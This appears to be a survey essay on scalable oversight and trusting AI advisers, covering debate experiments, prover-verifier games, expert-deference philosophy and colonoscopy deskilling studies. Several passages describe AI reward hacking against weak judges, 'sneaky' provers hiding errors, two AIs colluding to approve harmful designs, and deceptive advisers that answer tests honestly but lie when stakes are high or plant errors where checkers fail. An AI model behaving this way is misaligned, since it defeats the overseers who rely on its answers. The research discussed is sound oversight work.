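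In 2022 experiments, short debates did not help people answer questions about a story. Debate did better when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges got 88% right, compared with 60% without help. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. Part of the benefit probably came from quotations, which wouldn't help someone who has all the evidence but can't work out what follows from it.

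In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the debaters had no hidden text. The 507 human judges were not experts, and chose between two statements about little-known subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half began with a mistaken belief about their subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

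| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI adviser, arguing for either statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate with one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a vote among several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with confident judges' votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but the judges were right only 41.3% of the time at the start, so they would have improved just by guessing at random, which is right half the time. Even the best method left more than a third of the groups with the wrong answer. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. Their confidence was more useful, since judges who said they were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time.

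Other experiments use a weaker AI as the judge. Elasky and colleagues had one model write a program or solve a puzzle, a second copy criticise the answer and a weaker model decide whether it was right. The critic helped in three of the five pairings they tried. In those, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the judge took the criticism on trust and merely summarised it. A critic can provide a certificate by giving a specific input on which a program fails, but this helps only if the judge runs the program. Further rounds of argument made no difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent criticism.

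Debate may also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model earned rewards when a weaker AI judge accepted its solutions to maths problems. It soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, much as models trained for human approval can learn to sound right. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. But Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers.

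All of this assumes that the AIs really are opponents. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* warns that two advanced AIs might make a deal, in which one approves the other's harmful design in return for a share of the gains. Interactive proofs with several provers have the same problem, because they are convincing only if the provers can't talk to each other. Aaronson compares them to a detective questioning two suspects in separate cells. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the AIs instead cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. This makes the judge's task easier but relies more on the AIs being honest.

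Debate also becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between the supervisor and the AI widens. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others that compared four kinds of oversight game. For any given gap, debate worked best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised AI became stronger.

### Training AIs to write checkable answers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make the answers themselves easier to check. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for writing correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for writing wrong solutions that it accepted. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

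As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only the small model had checked solutions during training. They also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. So the method makes an honest model's work easier to check, but the same kind of training can teach a dishonest model to hide its mistakes from people.

It also reduces accuracy, an effect researchers call the "legibility tax". The helpful prover ended up less accurate than a model trained only to be correct. This is probably because the prover gets little reward for correct solutions that the verifier rejects, so training does less to teach it methods the verifier can't follow. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, February 2026) proposed using two models, one trained only to be correct and another trained to translate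 the first model's solutions into a form that a weaker system can check, without changing the answer.

The translation does not have to describe how the first model found the answer. But no translator can help if the answer cannot be put in a form that can be checked, for example because it depends on thousands of small details that follow no rule.

### Dividing the check among many people

When an answer is too long for one person to check, many people could each check a part of it. Christiano's thought experiment HCH takes this idea to the extreme. As Wentworth describes it, a person does a little work on a question and hands smaller questions to a few helpers, who do the same, until the questions are small enough to answer immediately. If everyone passed on three questions, ten levels of delegation would produce 59,049 questions at the bottom.

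In 2021 Jeffrey Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise books. It summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, until it had covered the whole book. The people training it could judge each step by comparing a summary with the text it was based on, so they didn't have to read the book. Readers who knew the whole books found a few of the final summaries as good as ones written by people, but many read like lists of events and missed how the story fitted together.

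Formal proofs are easy to check in parts because each step is valid or invalid regardless of the others. In other work, the whole can be wrong even when every part is right. One engineer may correctly confirm that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes, and another that no lorry on the route weighs more than 35, but the bridge could still be overloaded if two lorries cross at once.

A deceptive adviser could also exploit mistakes that most people make. Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, and each checker judges a single step with 99% accuracy. The checkers will probably catch the wrong step, but will also reject about ten good ones. If their mistakes are random, a second round of checking will separate the wrong step from the good ones. But if the adviser has placed the error where nearly everyone goes wrong, more checkers of the same kind will make the same mistake.

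A more varied group may help. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI judges, panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models went from 58% to 64% correct after discussing a debate, while panels of seven copies of one model went from 51% to 48%. In the panels of identical judges, minority judges often gave in to the majority, more often when they were right than when they were wrong. All these judges, like the human ones, read the whole debate, so the results don't show how well a group would do if each member saw only part of it.

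### When a check is enough

People can accept advice they do not understand if a check covers everything that matters to them and they can trust its result without trusting the adviser. Few kinds of advice fully meet both conditions.

| Advice | What people can check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The factors of a number | Whether they multiply to give it | Nothing about the answer |
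| A theorem with a Lean proof | Whether the formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether it is the statement they wanted |
| A computer program | Whether it passes their tests | How it behaves in cases they did not test |
| A new drug | Whether patients in a trial do better than others | Effects that appear later or that nobody measured |
| A pension reform | Whether the sums add up | Most of what it will do to people's lives |

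For the first two kinds, it doesn't matter whether the adviser is honest or how much cleverer it is than the people checking. For the program and the drug, honesty matters more, since an adviser that knows the tests could design something that passes them and fails later. People can reduce the risk by keeping the tests secret and introducing the product gradually, so they can withdraw it if something goes wrong. Gradual introduction only helps if the harm shows up early and they can undo it.

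People can also ask for advice in a form they can check. A company that can't confirm which delivery route is the shortest can ask for one under 500 kilometres. A hospital can ask an AI adviser for ten possible drugs and test them, instead of asking it to redesign the health service. People who do this may have to pass up better advice that they can't check. They can't verify a pension reform in advance, however they word the request. They can check the arithmetic, but for the rest they have to judge the arguments themselves, rely on the adviser or do without the advice.

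## When is it reasonable to rely on an adviser one cannot follow?

People rely every day on advice they can't check, and usually they are right to. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to do it for all of them. Epistemic dependence means believing something because someone else has reasons for it that you don't have yourself.

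Hardwig argues that it is often rational to rely on an expert whose reasons you can't follow. Suppose a doctor has good reasons to think that your irregular heartbeat is harmless, and you have good reasons to think that the doctor examined you properly. Then you also have a good reason to believe that it is harmless, even if you couldn't follow the doctor's reasons. If you insisted on judging everything for yourself, your beliefs would be cruder and less reliable. You may raise objections, but only someone with the doctor's training can tell whether they are good. Hardwig does allow people to refuse to defer when they have grounds to think an expert is lying, has something to gain or is covering up for colleagues.

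Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups then searched more than two million pictures for the 47 events that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it.

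In both cases, some person had the reasons for each part of the result. Hardwig says a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence, but with an AI adviser it may end with a machine. When mathematicians accepted the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, none of their colleagues understood the whole proof. They could rely on Lean's check of the proof, but most advice comes without such a check.

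### Choosing whom to trust

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) objects that Hardwig makes trust in experts seem blind. He asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and suggests five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, their interests, their track records, appraisals of their competence, and agreement from other experts. People can look for the same evidence about an AI adviser, but much of it is weaker.

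Novices can seldom judge an expert's arguments directly, because the arguments rest on claims that only experts can assess. But novices can follow how a debate goes, and if one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. Language models can write polished answers on any subject, including wrong ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that showing a model's step-by-step reasoning encourages people to credit the model with superior thinking and defer to it. The experiments with hints showed that this reasoning may also leave out what produced the answer.

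Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word, however many followers he has.

Suppose an expert would endorse a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true, so if you began undecided, you should now be 80% confident. If a second, equally good expert independently endorses the claim, the two endorsements together are 16 times as likely if it is true, and your confidence should rise to about 94%. If the second expert only repeats what the first says, your confidence should stay at 80%. A second endorsement should raise your confidence only to the extent that the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is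 right than when the first is wrong.

Two AI models may be close to a guru and his follower if they learned from much the same text, or if one learned from the other's answers. Asking ten related models is much less useful than it seems. If you are 80% confident in one model's answer, and a second model agrees with the first 99% of the time when the first is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong, the second model's agreement should raise your confidence only to about 81.5%.

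Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Copying can provide evidence. If a hospital adopts a model after testing it against ten others, its choice is a reason to trust that model. But a model that has simply learned another model's answers in training has made no such comparison.

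Appraisals of human experts include degrees and professional licences. According to Goldman, these credentials show that someone has mastered the methods and facts that established experts consider fundamental. An AI may do very well on exams covering the same material. But if it knows things its examiners don't, they can't write an exam on that knowledge, which is the part that matters most.

Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Users of an AI adviser can find out who owns it and how the owner makes money, but it is much harder to find out what its training has led it to aim at, such as pleasing the user. If every developer trains for users' approval, all the advisers may share this bias, and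 then comparing them won't expose it.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Ordinary people can't confirm today that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right has shown knowledge that novices can recognise without having it themselves.

An AI adviser can build a record quickly. If it has answered 1,000 test questions without a mistake, people can be about 95% confident that it gets fewer than 3 in 1,000 wrong, since an adviser with that error rate would have only a 5% chance of a perfect score. But this applies only to questions of the same kind as those in the test. Success at predicting how proteins fold is weak evidence that an adviser will be right about pensions. People also choose test questions whose answers they can check, and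 these may differ from the questions on which they most need advice. A deceptive adviser could also answer test questions honestly and lie only when the stakes were high.

An AI's track record also goes out of date because developers replace their models every few months, whereas a doctor with a twenty-year record is still the same person. By the time people know whether an AI's advice on pensions was good, they will be consulting a very different system.

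### Can an AI be an authority?

Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for you if it is much better placed than you to find out the truth about a subject and can help you do so. Some add that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises Hauswald's 2025 argument that AI systems can count as authorities because of the role they play. As with human authorities, they know more than their users, their reasoning is hard to follow, and people defer to them.

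*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions are, and rejects the idea that this accuracy could give people a duty to rely on them. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Mizrahi replies to Hauswald that a language model can't be an authority because nobody can hold it responsible for its output.

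Whether people should rely on an adviser's answers matters more than whether it is called an "authority". People can trust a thermometer without thinking of it as an expert. But Mizrahi's point has a practical side, because a doctor who gives careless advice may lose their licence, which gives patients a reason to expect care. For an AI adviser, the developer or the hospital that uses it would have to bear that responsibility.

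*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines how far people should defer to AI. One view, "preemptionism", holds that a reliable authority's verdict should replace your own reasons instead of being added to them. The argument for it is that you will be right more often. Suppose an adviser gets 95% of some kind of yes-or-no question right, you get 70% right, and your mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's. On 1,000 questions, you would disagree 320 times, and the adviser would be right in 285 of those cases. You would get 950 questions right if you always followed the adviser, but only about 925 if you followed your own view in a randomly chosen tenth of the disagreements.

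Lange objects that the adviser may not know everything you know, and that users may wrongly assume it does because it is so often right. AI systems also lack some of the signs, such as hesitation, by which people notice that a human expert is out of their depth. And a doctor who gives up their own reasons for an unexplained verdict gets no reasons in return. Lange therefore recommends deferring to a proven AI system by default, but withholding or reconsidering deference in any of four situations:

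1. The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
3. A human expert or another AI of comparable reliability disagrees.
4. You have evidence that it has probably not considered.

These conditions help if they pick out disagreements in which the adviser is wrong. For example, it may recommend a drug without knowing that you are allergic to it. If you could recognise 20 of the 35 disagreements in which you were right, and followed the adviser in all the others, you would get 970 questions right. When none of the conditions holds, Lange's user defers just as a preemptionist would, so the two views are closer than they appear. Applying the conditions also takes some expertise. Lange thinks few of today's systems have earned such deference. Some medical imaging systems come close because they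 do one narrow task and doctors have tested them thoroughly.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who engaged with the reasoning. But such a result depends on how good the AI is, and people who know much less than their adviser could make worse decisions by scrutinizing its advice.

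### What people give up

Even when following an adviser is the most accurate policy, people who receive only answers are less able to notice its mistakes, handle new cases or manage without it. Suppose an AI tells the operators of a town's waterworks how much chlorine to add each day. An operator who understands the advice knows that river water needs more chlorine after a storm, because the storm washes in soil and rotting leaves that use it up. If a sensor fails and the AI recommends the usual dose after a storm, this operator will suspect a mistake, while an operator who sees only the recommended dose won't. The first operator can also work out that a village with a clear well needs less chlorine, and can choose a sensible dose if a flood cuts the connection to the AI.

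Understanding also affects what the townspeople can consent to. Chlorine kills germs, but it reacts with organic matter to form by-products that may slightly raise the risk of cancer. How to balance the risk of infection against the risk of cancer is partly a question of values. If nobody in the town knows about the trade-off, the adviser makes it for them, and they have consented only to using the adviser.

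These losses don't always matter. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes delegation as harmless when the delegate is reliable and few important situations require people to have the skill themselves. Most people can safely leave long division to a calculator. The waterworks is different, because the flood that cuts off the adviser may also make the water dangerous.

### Do professionals lose their skills?

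*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each decision a professional makes to leave a task to an AI may be sensible and efficient, but the lost practice adds up until the skill fades.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined at random whether the doctor had the system's help.

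The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the change. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648). The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers suggest that doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it.

Other explanations are possible, since the two periods involved different patients. The centres also did many more examinations, 1,382 compared with 795, after Poland suspended its national screening programme and they took more patients from their waiting lists. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the average number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

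Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the second period, a lower rate than they had earlier without it. This could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that using AI makes doctors worse at examining patients without it, and that trials comparing examinations with and without AI therefore overestimate how much it helps.

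Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a slightly different measure from the Polish one.

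| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. The group's later figure was higher than its first, but mainly because those who had found more polyps from the start did a larger share of the later examinations. The doctors also gained experience over those months, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

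Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. It is reasonable to worry about lasting harm to experienced doctors' skills, but there is little evidence of it so far.

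If reliance does weaken people's skills, it also weakens their ability to notice when they should stop relying on an AI. Lange hopes that watching for an AI's mistakes will keep people in practice, but good systems make few mistakes. If an AI gets one case in 1,000 wrong and a doctor reviews 20 cases a day, the doctor will see one about every ten working weeks.

Regular work without the AI is probably better practice. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who had asked an AI for help did worse once they lost access to it. How well they developed their skills was more closely associated with how much reasoning they still did themselves than with how often they had asked for help.

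### Choosing what you cannot picture

A patient can consent to an operation without knowing how the surgeon will do it, because the patient understands what it would mean to be free of pain or to lose the use of a hand. The patient can therefore leave the means to the surgeon and still judge the result. This no longer works if the patient can't understand the result either.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people already make choices in ordinary life whose outcomes they can't fully understand beforehand. People who have never had a child can't know what being a parent will be like for them, and becoming one may change what they care about. An AI adviser might propose something much stranger, such as a way to give people new senses or emotions. Accepting such a proposal would be much like picking one of two sealed boxes, where you choose the box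 but not its contents.

People can still choose an outcome based on the features they understand. They can ask whether anyone would die, whether people who disliked the change could leave, and whether it could be reversed after ten years. But even if the answers were all good, the outcome could still be bad in a way nobody had thought to ask about. If people took the adviser's word that the outcome was good, they would be relying on moral testimony about something they could not imagine.

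*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report about the diamond in the vault, discusses letting people who have had time to learn more decide whether a strange future is good. Until then, the AI would keep people safe and leave them free to think. People today would have to judge only whom to trust with the next step. For example, you might trust yourself after a month of study, and that later self might trust a group who had studied for a year.

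Knowing what people need to decide well is easier than deciding for them. People in 1800 could not have judged whether the internet would be good, but they could have wanted their descendants to be alive, free to argue and able to change course. Leaving a decision to people who will understand it better works only if the decision can wait. A patient with a month to live can't spend ten years studying medicine before choosing a treatment.

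The adviser would also be teaching the people who will later judge its plans. After a year of lessons, they might approve of whatever it had taught them to like. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar problem with advertisements. If you don't know how different advertisements would affect your values, you have no strong preference about which one you see, so you would be equally willing to leave a decision to your future self, whichever one you saw.

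Suppose there are 100 advertisements for 100 different watches, and each would make you want the watch it shows. If you see the 37th, you will be delighted with the 37th watch. But if you had seen any of the others, you would have preferred the watch in that one, so your enthusiasm comes from the advertisement rather than the watch. Someone could never learn this by asking only how you feel after seeing the 37th advertisement.

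The comparison works because the advertisements influence people in different ways. If all your possible future selves had learned from the same adviser, they might agree only because it had influenced them in the same way, like the guru's followers. You can't avoid this by refusing to let anything change your mind, because then you would learn nothing. And if you don't yet understand a subject, you will find it hard to tell whether a later self has learned the truth about it or merely adopted the adviser's opinions.

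People could ask the AI whether it has manipulated anyone. But if it reports what people would believe instead of what it knows, it will say no whenever they haven't noticed the manipulation. The proposal therefore still depends on the AI answering honestly, though the question is more familiar than whether a strange future is good.

People could also randomly choose some members of a group to study the matter without the adviser while the rest use it. If the two sets of people reached different conclusions, the adviser would probably be the cause, but people would still have to work out whether it had taught its users something or misled them.
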